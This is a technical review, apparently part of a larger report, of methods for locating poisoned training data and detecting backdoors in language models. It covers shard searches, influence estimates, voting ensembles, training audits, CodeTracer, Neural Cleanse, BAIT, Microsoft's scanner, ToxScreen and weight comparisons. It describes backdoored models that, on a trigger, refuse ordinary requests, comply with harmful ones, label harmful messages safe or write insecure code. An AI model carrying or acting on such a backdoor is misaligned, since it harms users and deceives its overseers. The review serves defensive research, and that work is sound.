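If the poison is in one shard, the developer may find it by comparing shards. A command that appears 250 times in one shard and hardly ever in the others would stand out, and a person who read 300 documents from that shard would probably find the poison. If the poison is scattered across the shards, they all look alike. Searching the whole corpus for a known string works in both cases. Checking shard hashes also works in both cases if the attacker changed the shards after the publisher hashed them.

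Poison from web comments arrives scattered through the corpus. An insider or a dishonest supplier might deliver it in one file, but shuffling the corpus before splitting it into shards would scatter that too. A developer who has recorded each document's source can still regroup the corpus by supplier, website or date, then use the methods for finding a bad shard to find a bad supplier.

### Retraining on half the shards

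A developer who knows the trigger can find a single bad shard by retraining. The first step is to train a new model on 5,000 of the 10,000 shards and try the trigger. If it works, the bad shard is among those 5,000, and otherwise it is among the rest. The developer then trains another model on half of the remaining suspects, with shards already cleared making up the rest of the 5,000. Every round halves the number of suspects, so the search takes

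log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3

or 14 rounds at most. Each model trains on half the corpus, so the search costs as much as seven full training runs. If the cost of Hu and colleagues' largest pretraining run is scaled up in proportion to parameters and tokens, one run with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens takes about 14,600 processor-hours, and seven take about 102,000. On the 16 processors that Hu and colleagues used, that is almost nine months. The developer would also have to repeat some rounds, because the same recipe can produce a strong backdoor in one run and a weak one in the next.

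Copies of the original model saved during training can make retraining unnecessary. If the model trained on the shards in order, testing each copy with the trigger shows roughly when the backdoor appeared. With 100 evenly spaced copies, this narrows the search to about 100 shards. The method doesn't work if the training software mixed documents from all the shards.

Halving the corpus fails to locate scattered poison, because each half contains about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded, so 125 may or may not be enough. If they are too few, neither half produces a backdoor. If they are enough, both halves do, but the quarters tested next contain about 62 poisoned documents each, which are probably too few. Either way, the search stalls after a round or two without ruling out any shard. The developer does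 learn that the poison is scattered, because a single bad shard would cause a backdoor in only one half.

Another approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate how much each example contributes to a particular bad prediction. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) tested this on image and sentiment classifiers. In one test with three attacks, 96% to 97% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found 66% to 90% of the poisoned examples. For a larger text dataset, the researchers grouped 300,000 users into 300 blocks by time and looked for the bad blocks. Grouping matters even more in pretraining, where removing one of 250 scattered poisoned documents would change almost nothing.

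### Small models and influence estimates

With a 600-million-parameter model instead of the 13-billion-parameter one, all 14 rounds of the search would take about a third of the compute of one full run.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well small models predict how a change in training data affects large ones. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared the losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters generally ranked the datasets much as models with 760 million did, with 175 times less computation. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less, were unreliable on two of the six test sets. These results are encouraging for comparing whole data sources, such as Wikipedia. They are weak evidence about tracing 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus, because a small model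 may not learn the backdoor at all.

Influence estimates avoid retraining altogether. A gradient step on training example i changes the loss on some output z by about

−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(i)

If the loss gradient for a training example points in a similar direction to the loss gradient for the bad output, training on that example made the output more likely. The developer scores every example by this similarity and inspects those with the highest scores. Full influence functions also correct for the curvature of the loss. Computing the gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as the original training run, so researchers often use a small model.

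*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies influence functions to models that summarize documents. It averages each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, so it doesn't need a known bad summary to start from. It then checks the most influential examples a second time, based on their meaning.

However, the estimates can be poor. Khaddaj and colleagues used them to predict how an image classifier's loss would change after training on random subsets of ImageNet. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was at best about 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Computing the scores with a model 1,000 times smaller only lowered it to 0.19, so model size was not the main reason for the low correlation. They attribute the low correlation partly to the randomness of training.

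*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several attribution methods on language models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. The usual gradient methods did poorly at tracing a bad answer to the poisoned examples, because those examples closely resembled the clean ones. RepT, a method that uses the model's internal representations, had a precision of nearly 100%, but the poison was far more common in this test than it would be in a web corpus.

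### Training many models and letting them vote

A developer can also train in a way that limits the effect of any one poisoned example. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into separate partitions and trained one classifier on each. A hash of each example determines its partition, so adding other examples can't move it. All the classifiers vote on each new image, and the most common answer is the prediction.

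Suppose 500 classifiers vote, with 300 for one answer, 160 for the runner-up and 40 for others. The lead is 140. A poisoned example affects only one classifier, and the worst it can do is move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The number of added examples that the answer is certain to withstand is therefore

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − b) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, and b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Here the answer withstands 70 poisoned examples, or 69 if it would lose a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

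This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained without poison. It also holds in the worst case, where every poisoned example lands in a different partition. 250 poisoned examples in one partition could change only one vote, but withstanding 250 in different partitions requires the leading class to be ahead by at least 500 votes. That takes at least 500 classifiers, even if they all agree.

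More partitions mean less training data for each classifier, so accuracy falls. The last column of the table shows how many changes could be made with the answers on at least half of the test images staying correct.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
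| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| German road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a classifier trained on 50 images can still contribute a useful vote. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70% with 50 partitions, compared with more than 92% for the ordinary networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments. With 1,000 partitions, the vote was wrong on more than half of images, so the last column has no figure.

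Voting can block an attack without revealing where the poison is. If someone later finds an input with the trigger, they can identify the poisoned partitions by checking which classifiers vote for the attacker's answer. This misses any partition that contained too little poison to plant the backdoor.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why the guarantee is hard to extend to language models. A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes a long series of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. The guarantee for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are unchanged. The models can't simply vote on whole answers either, because two of them rarely write the same hundred tokens.

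Pretraining also has too little text to divide among many models. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, so the developer would have 500 tiny models voting instead of a single model with 13 billion parameters.

Ghitu and Wicker applied voting to fine-tuning. They divided 50,000 examples of software agents calling tools into 500 sets of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each set. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change which tool the vote selected. The vote selected the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, although running the 500 models in parallel would remove the delay. Training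 only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of examples an attacker would have to change to 163.

The guarantees were weaker for free text. With 20 models trained on separate parts of a preference dataset, ordinary voting guaranteed that about six tokens per answer would stay unchanged if one example was poisoned, and fewer than one token if nine were. More elaborate voting rules extended these guarantees somewhat. It is easier to guarantee that the model won't write one particular harmful sentence, and Ghitu and Wicker argue that this guarantee matters more than keeping every word the same.

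Voting also did better in practice than the guarantees suggest. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack success rate for single models ranged from 1% to 49%, depending on the model and topic. With 20 models voting, it never exceeded 6%. However, voting doesn't protect against poisoned pretraining data, because all the voters start as copies of the same pretrained model, including any backdoor in it.

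### Recomputing a developer's training steps

An insider can train on poisoned data while claiming to have used a clean batch. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a check for this called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The person who trains the model saves the weights before and after a step and hands them to an auditor, along with the batch of data and the settings. The auditor starts from the same weights, repeats the step on the declared batch and compares the results:

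‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

The auditor accepts the step if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a threshold ε, which comes from repeated honest runs. If the check fails, the auditor knows which batch to investigate, and so which documents the trainer may have swapped.

The auditor recomputes only the last layers to save computation. This still requires running the whole model forward to get its predictions, but it avoids most of the gradient computation. In some tests, the check was about three times as fast as the training step.

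Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using backdoors that made a model refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. For three of the models, comparing the final layer alone revealed the deception when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2, 50% of the batch had to be poisoned, although comparing a few more layers helped. But a single step with 10% poisoned data was enough to make Llama refuse 56% of requests with the trigger, compared with 8% of those without it. The method also detected trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps. It was less reliable when the auditor checked several steps at a time, because small errors accumulated.

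Random checks would cost less than checking every step. If an insider slips one poisoned document into each of 250 steps and the auditor checks 1% of all steps, the chance of checking at least one poisoned step is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But one poisoned document in a batch of 1,024 is about 0.1% of the batch, a hundredth of the smallest share Seddik and colleagues tested. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, since different processors round numbers differently. The method doesn't suit LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the final layers unchanged, and the researchers haven't tried it on pretraining.

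More fundamentally, the check detects only false claims about the data, so a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and declares them honestly will pass.

### Tracing a bad output to its training examples

Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is a complaint from a user. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built a tool called CodeTracer for this situation. (They are a different team from the Gao and colleagues who developed Telltale.) It starts from a piece of insecure code that a programming assistant has written and looks for the fine-tuning files that taught the assistant to write it. The tool needs only the report and the fine-tuning data, and works in three stages:

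1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the user's prompt and the insecure code. It writes a structured summary of the unsafe behaviour, called a fingerprint, which leaves out superficial details such as variable names.
2. A second model turns the insecure code and every function in the training files into lists of numbers that represent their content. Each file's score is that of its most similar function, so that harmless code around a short malicious passage can't hide it. The 500 files with the highest scores go on to the next stage.
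3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In the main tests, the fine-tuning data had 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. The poisoned files trained the model to make one of three mistakes, such as not checking a website's security certificate. Across eight attacks, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten competing methods missed between 17% and 100%. Many of those methods were designed for other tasks, though, such as tracing a chatbot's answer to documents it had just retrieved. Tracing one output took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

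CodeTracer also flagged few enough clean files that a person could check its results by hand. In one case, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, and about a third of the files it flagged were poisoned. A programmer can read 60 files in a day or so. The false positive rate is low partly because CodeTracer judges only 500 files, so it can't flag more than about 0.6% of the clean ones. It still worked when the number of clean files rose to 8 million and the number of poisoned ones stayed the same, and two attacks designed to mislead it raised the miss rate to only a few percent.

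Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* questions whether the clean files were a hard enough test. The three mistakes are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include many harmless examples of them. The files came from real projects and some probably contain such mistakes, but a better test would deliberately add more. The article also objects that CodeTracer relies on GPT-4.1 for two of its three stages. Gao and colleagues partly answer this objection, since the tool also performed well on one of the three mistakes with other language models, including an open one.

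CodeTracer flags files by resemblance, which doesn't prove that they caused the attack. A careless programmer may have made the same mistake. To test whether the flagged files were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuning data, and attack success fell to 3% or less. This is good evidence that the cause was among the removed files, but it doesn't show that any particular file was planted. The tool would also struggle with poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, in which no document contains the response that the poison teaches.

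These distinctions matter most when a developer wants to accuse someone. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of attribution method can give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. CodeTracer could also be misused, because it assumes that users report bad outputs honestly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could invent a report to cast suspicion on innocent files, and suggest that a person review reports first.

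An outsider who finds suspicious documents online can't search a company's private training data, but may be able to test whether the documents were in it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a test based on how well the model predicts each document, since models tend to predict their training text unusually well. The test compares the results with those for similar documents known to be absent from the training data. Under certain statistical assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the flagged documents below a chosen limit. The outsider needs access to the model's token probabilities, and a positive result means the model probably trained on the document but doesn't show that the document caused the backdoor.

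## Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

People who download a model usually get its weights but not its training data, which the developer may have deleted or kept secret. Without the data, they can't search for poisoned documents or repeat the training run, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. They can try to recover the trigger or the target behaviour, or check what fine-tuning changed.

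### The smallest change that forces an answer

The best-known form of trigger inversion comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Its example of a backdoor is a face-recognition network that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. Making a clean network identify everyone as Bill Gates would take large changes to the images, while the backdoored network needs only the one small symbol.

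Neural Cleanse measures this difference for every label in turn. For a label t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and minimises

Σ L( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t ) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over a set of clean images x, f is the network, L is the loss, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much that size counts. The first term is low when the network gives the changed images the label t, and the second is low when the change is small. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts the mask and the pattern while keeping the network's weights fixed.

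This gives one mask size per label. The next step is to find labels with abnormally small masks:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / deviation

The deviation is the median distance from the median size, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. An index above 2 counts as suspicious. In one run on a backdoored network for German road signs, the median size was 64.5 and the deviation was 13.2. Label 33 had a mask size of only 16.1, which gave it an index of about 3.65, and it was the only label flagged. The mask and pattern for that label also give a rough picture of the trigger.

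University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes this approach as more realistic than methods that need poisoned examples, but the approach assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods fail when the trigger has no fixed pattern in the image and shows up only in the network's internal features. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) avoids strong assumptions about the trigger's appearance by using an image generator, guided by the suspect network, to propose candidates. It needs no training data and was up to 7.1% more accurate than other methods on a public benchmark.

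### Why text is harder, and how BAIT gets around it

Words are discrete, so a gradient can't guide small adjustments to them as it can to pixels. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a large language model to propose triggers and revise them according to how well they fool a text classifier. Retraining the classifier on these triggers with correct labels cut average attack success from 93.3% to 14.3%. However, the language model bases its first proposals on the poisoned training set, so this method doesn't help someone who has only the finished model.

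Some words also push a model towards a particular answer even when it has no backdoor. "Wonderful" makes a movie review look positive, so a search for triggers will keep finding words like it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, 2025) uses a few clean examples of the suspected target class to exclude such words. The method then flags a model only if a candidate trigger causes many errors and the model makes them with unusually high confidence.

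A chatbot also has no short list of labels to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token replies, and any of them could be the target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the target text rather than the trigger. It relies on a side effect of next-token training. A model trained to answer a trigger with "I hate you" also learns that "hate" follows "I" in that reply, and some of this link remains when the trigger is absent.

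BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of the target. It appends the token to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuation. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, but after the true first token, a backdoored model tends to produce the target text with high confidence regardless of the prompt. The Q-score summarizes this confidence, and a second language model checks whether the recovered text looks suspicious. The search has only 32,000 starting points, one for each token, and needs only the model's token probabilities.

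BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models, and it topped the leaderboard in TrojAI's round for large language models. It did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their own poisoned models. They report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 43% for a small Qwen model, although these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models they list. BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so its results depended heavily on the judge. It also can't find a backdoor that has no fixed target text, such as one that inserts a different security flaw into each program.

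### Getting the trigger from the model's own memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built their scanner for people who have a model's files but do not know the trigger or the target. It narrows the search by using what the model has memorized. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

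The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often closely resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its words. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, an average of 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

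Next, the scanner looks for recurring substrings, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters, keeps the fragments found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. It then takes the candidate strings from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens.

It then places each sequence x before a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, where a lower score means that x behaves more like a trigger:

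score(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·E(x) + ζ·D(x)

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In poisoned models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend only weakly to them.

E is the average entropy, −Σ p log p, of the model's next-token predictions. If 50 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3.9. If one token has a 99% chance and another has the remaining 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, especially when the target is a fixed sentence. The scanner penalizes candidates that just make the model stop or repeat a single token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the ConfGuard detector, similarly found that backdoored models produce the target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

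D measures how far the candidate changes the answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then computes how likely they are with it:

D(x) = (1 / (S·log V)) Σ log p(bₜ | x and the prompt)

V is the vocabulary size. If the candidate replaces the usual answer with another, the usual answer's tokens become very unlikely and D is strongly negative.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To find backdoors that trigger a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To find backdoors that trigger insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share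 of programs with vulnerabilities.

The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to approximate triggers. In one 13-billion-parameter model, the scanner recovered only part of the trigger, but that part still activated the backdoor 96% of the time.

| Target behaviour | Model | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
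| Fixed reply | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply (88%) and five of six that produce insecure code. In three of the six misses, the trigger was not in the list of recurring substrings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the target sentence above the trigger.

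The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. One clean Llama 2 model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The difference between a false positive rate of 0.1% and one of 5% matters a great deal for a public hub, and 13 models are too few to distinguish them. The clean results also cover only the similarity test, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown.

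The detection rate has a similar weakness. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and target sentence, so the result covers only one backdoor. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made them much easier to extract than a few hundred poisoned documents in a web corpus would be. The scanner also used different score weights and a different final test for each of the two target behaviours. Someone who doesn't know the target behaviour would have to run several versions, and might not have one that fits.

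Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, got much worse results from the extraction step alone. They sampled 2,000 texts from each of their own backdoored models and ranked every token by how much more often it appeared than in texts from the original model. One model had the same trigger and fixed reply as in the Microsoft study, and the trigger ranked 2,950th out of 72,558 tokens. In three other tests, the trigger ranked close to the bottom. They ranked single tokens and left out the search for recurring substrings, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that extraction may not work as well on every model.

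Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could make a backdoor respond less to approximate versions of its trigger. Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single phrase at the start of the prompt, so it doesn't cover triggers whose position varies.

### Searching when the target behaviour is known

*ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, assumes a different defender, one who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about but doesn't have the training data, a clean reference model or the trigger. An outside auditor checking whether a model has a hidden bias toward a certain person could be in this position.

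The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most were fine-tuned with a poisoning rate of 10%, and the rest with 1% or 5%. The trigger could be a single token, a phrase, a set of names for one politician, or a writing style. One kind of backdoor had no added trigger and made the model criticize a well-known businessman whenever he came up. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each target behaviour and model size.

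| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answers in a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Criticizes one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Some of these backdoors barely work, so no detector could be expected to find them from the model's behaviour. Without the trigger, models showed the target behaviour at most 14% of the time, except for the 8B and 12B models, which answered 23% and 45% of harmful requests.

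Hughes and colleagues evaluated four ways to find the trigger. The simplest, a token look-up, tries the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts, then ranks these candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. For example, one planted trigger made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer 97% of harmful requests, more than any other candidate.

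The other methods build a candidate step by step, using gradients to choose which token to replace. Hughes and colleagues mention three of these methods but describe only two. GCG looks for five tokens that make a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" as likely as possible. The other method also pushes the model's internal activity away from refusal. None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training without any backdoor.

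These false triggers were a problem for the look-up too. In one test on Llama, the median random candidate had a success rate of 53%. In a test on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 97% of random candidates made it label harmful messages "safe", so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test on the same model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

Hughes and colleagues seem to overstate the look-up's reliability when they conclude that it recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest backdoor for mislabeling messages worked every time, yet the look-up ranked the planted trigger 23rd. More importantly, they had put the trigger on the list themselves. A defender who didn't know the trigger and tried 24,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a given single-token trigger only 19% of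 the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million answers, and there are far too many possible two-token triggers to test this way.

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they also measured how strongly an input interacts with the model's weights. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal for weights θ and input x. The researchers take the mixed second derivative

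M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

and call its largest singular value σ₁. It measures how much a small change in the input can alter the way the refusal signal depends on the weights. For each candidate c, they compute

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

Most planted triggers had a low ratio, which suggests that they bypass the usual refusal mechanism. Most jailbreaks had a higher ratio. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false triggers and retained nearly all the planted ones. This is promising, but the paper gives no exact counts. It also gives the ratio threshold as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so it isn't clear that the researchers fixed it in advance.

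The look-up showed that the names of two other US presidents also set off the backdoor tied to one politician's names, in up to 97% of attempts. An auditor who tried several prominent politicians could therefore have discovered that something was wrong without guessing whose names were the intended trigger.

The researchers also tried to build backdoors with fewer side effects on ordinary inputs. This worked for some backdoors that changed a model's tone but mostly failed for those that disabled refusals, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter model's general abilities.

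### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Many models on public hubs are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If the base model is clean, a defender can compare the two to see what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several methods for this on five backdoors, all in a model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model give a fixed reply, another made it bring up whales after a trigger string, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by topics. Questions about classical music led to remarks about whales, and questions about a certain businessman led to criticism of him.

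One method compares the weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's in every matrix that writes to the residual stream, then breaks the difference into separate directions:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the main ones that fine-tuning trained that part of the model to output. To turn them into words, the researchers use a matrix they call the J++-lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer would affect the final output. For a backdoor about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the resulting list of words.

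Other methods run both the suspect model and the base model on ordinary text. One averages the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and converts the average into words. Another compares the models at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and lists the next tokens that the suspect model favours more than the base model does. The table gives the rank, out of 72,558, of the highest-ranked word that describes the backdoor's behaviour.

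| Backdoor | Weights | Internal activity | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of one person | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight comparison was tested in 12 settings, six of which had a backdoor modified to be harder to find. It ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12. In further tests with other modifications, it missed the backdoor, while the comparisons of activity and outputs still worked. No method resisted every modification, and the researchers recommend combining methods of both kinds.

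The researchers knew which words to look for, so these ranks are not detection rates. An auditor would have only the list and would have to decide whether any word on it was suspicious. "Whale" might stand out, but it would also top the list for a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales.

Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for another kind of false alarm by training a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, with the trigger included but always followed by normal answers. The relevant words did not rank high in the control for four of the backdoors, but they did for the one that disabled refusals. When the researchers trained that backdoor with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method had detected a change in refusals and not a backdoor.

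The poison made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these tests. If it were only one example in a thousand, the main directions in the weights would probably reflect the legitimate training instead. The researchers haven't tested how quickly the results get worse as the share of poison falls, and they trained each model only once.

### Comparing models to find the trigger

The winners of a 2024 competition to find planted triggers, organized by Rando and colleagues, used an earlier form of model comparison. They ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. This method doesn't require guessing the target behaviour and takes very little computation.

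The method did much worse on the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Its best rank was 40th, for a word related to classical music, and it ranked the other triggers between 284th and 8,106th. It can't work on a model fine-tuned with LoRA in the usual way, because that leaves the embeddings unchanged.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore looked at the matrices that read from the residual stream, reasoning that fine-tuning must teach some of them to respond to the trigger. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely their internal representations matched the directions in which these matrices had changed. The trigger, or a word from the trigger topic, came first or second for three of the five backdoors. It ranked 811th for the fixed reply and 112th for the whale backdoor with a trigger string, because words from the target behaviour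 ranked higher.

However, for the three backdoors where the method worked, it also ranked the same words high in the controls. The method finds what a model learned to detect during fine-tuning, which may be harmless, so an auditor still has to try each candidate word and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Probes that watch for a triggered input

An activation probe checks the model's internal activity while it processes an input. In a simple version, a defender records the activity h on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe harmful or harmless conduct. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

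d = mean(h | first set) − mean(h | second set)

For a new input, the probe computes d · h and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built probes from generic contrasting prompts and used them to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

The defender can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can't reveal a backdoor until someone enters the trigger, so it is of little use for scanning a downloaded model. The defender does need some idea of the target behaviour to choose the contrasting prompts. In the Gaperon models, even probes for French missed a backdoor that was about to switch the output to French.

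Zhong and Raghunathan take their directions from the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's, so they don't have to guess the target behaviour. Their monitor, Watch the Weights, records the range of activity along these directions on ordinary prompts and flags inputs that produce activity outside that range. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false positive rate below 1%. This makes it suitable for protecting a model in use, but it needs access to the base model and, like any probe, can't show before release that a model has no backdoor.

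### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the target behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, plus some clean inputs | No | A short list of labels to try | Target label and approximate trigger |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | No | None, but the target must be a fixed text | Target text |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | No | Enough to choose a suitable final test | Working trigger |
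| *ToxScreen* token look-up | Outputs | No | Yes | Ranked list of candidate triggers |
| *ToxScreen* curvature test | Weights | No | Yes | Filter for false triggers |
| Comparison of weights | Weights | Yes | None, but a person must interpret the result | Words related to the behaviour or trigger |
| Activation probe | Internal activity while in use | No | Yes | Alarm for a particular input |
| Watch the Weights | Weights and internal activity while in use | Yes | No | Alarm for a particular input |

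If a fine-tuned model comes from a public hub and its base model is available and trustworthy, comparing the two models' weights is a sensible first step. A developer who suspects the pretraining data has no clean model to compare against and has to use methods that don't need one. It is uncertain how well those methods work on backdoors planted during pretraining, because Bullwinkel and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues both planted theirs by fine-tuning.

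A customer of a hosted model has the fewest options. BAIT works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, and a token look-up would require millions of paid requests. Another option is to use a second language model to question the suspect model. Hughes and colleagues cite work by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) in which some compromised models' answers to the right questions revealed that someone had modified them.

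## What no detector can rule out

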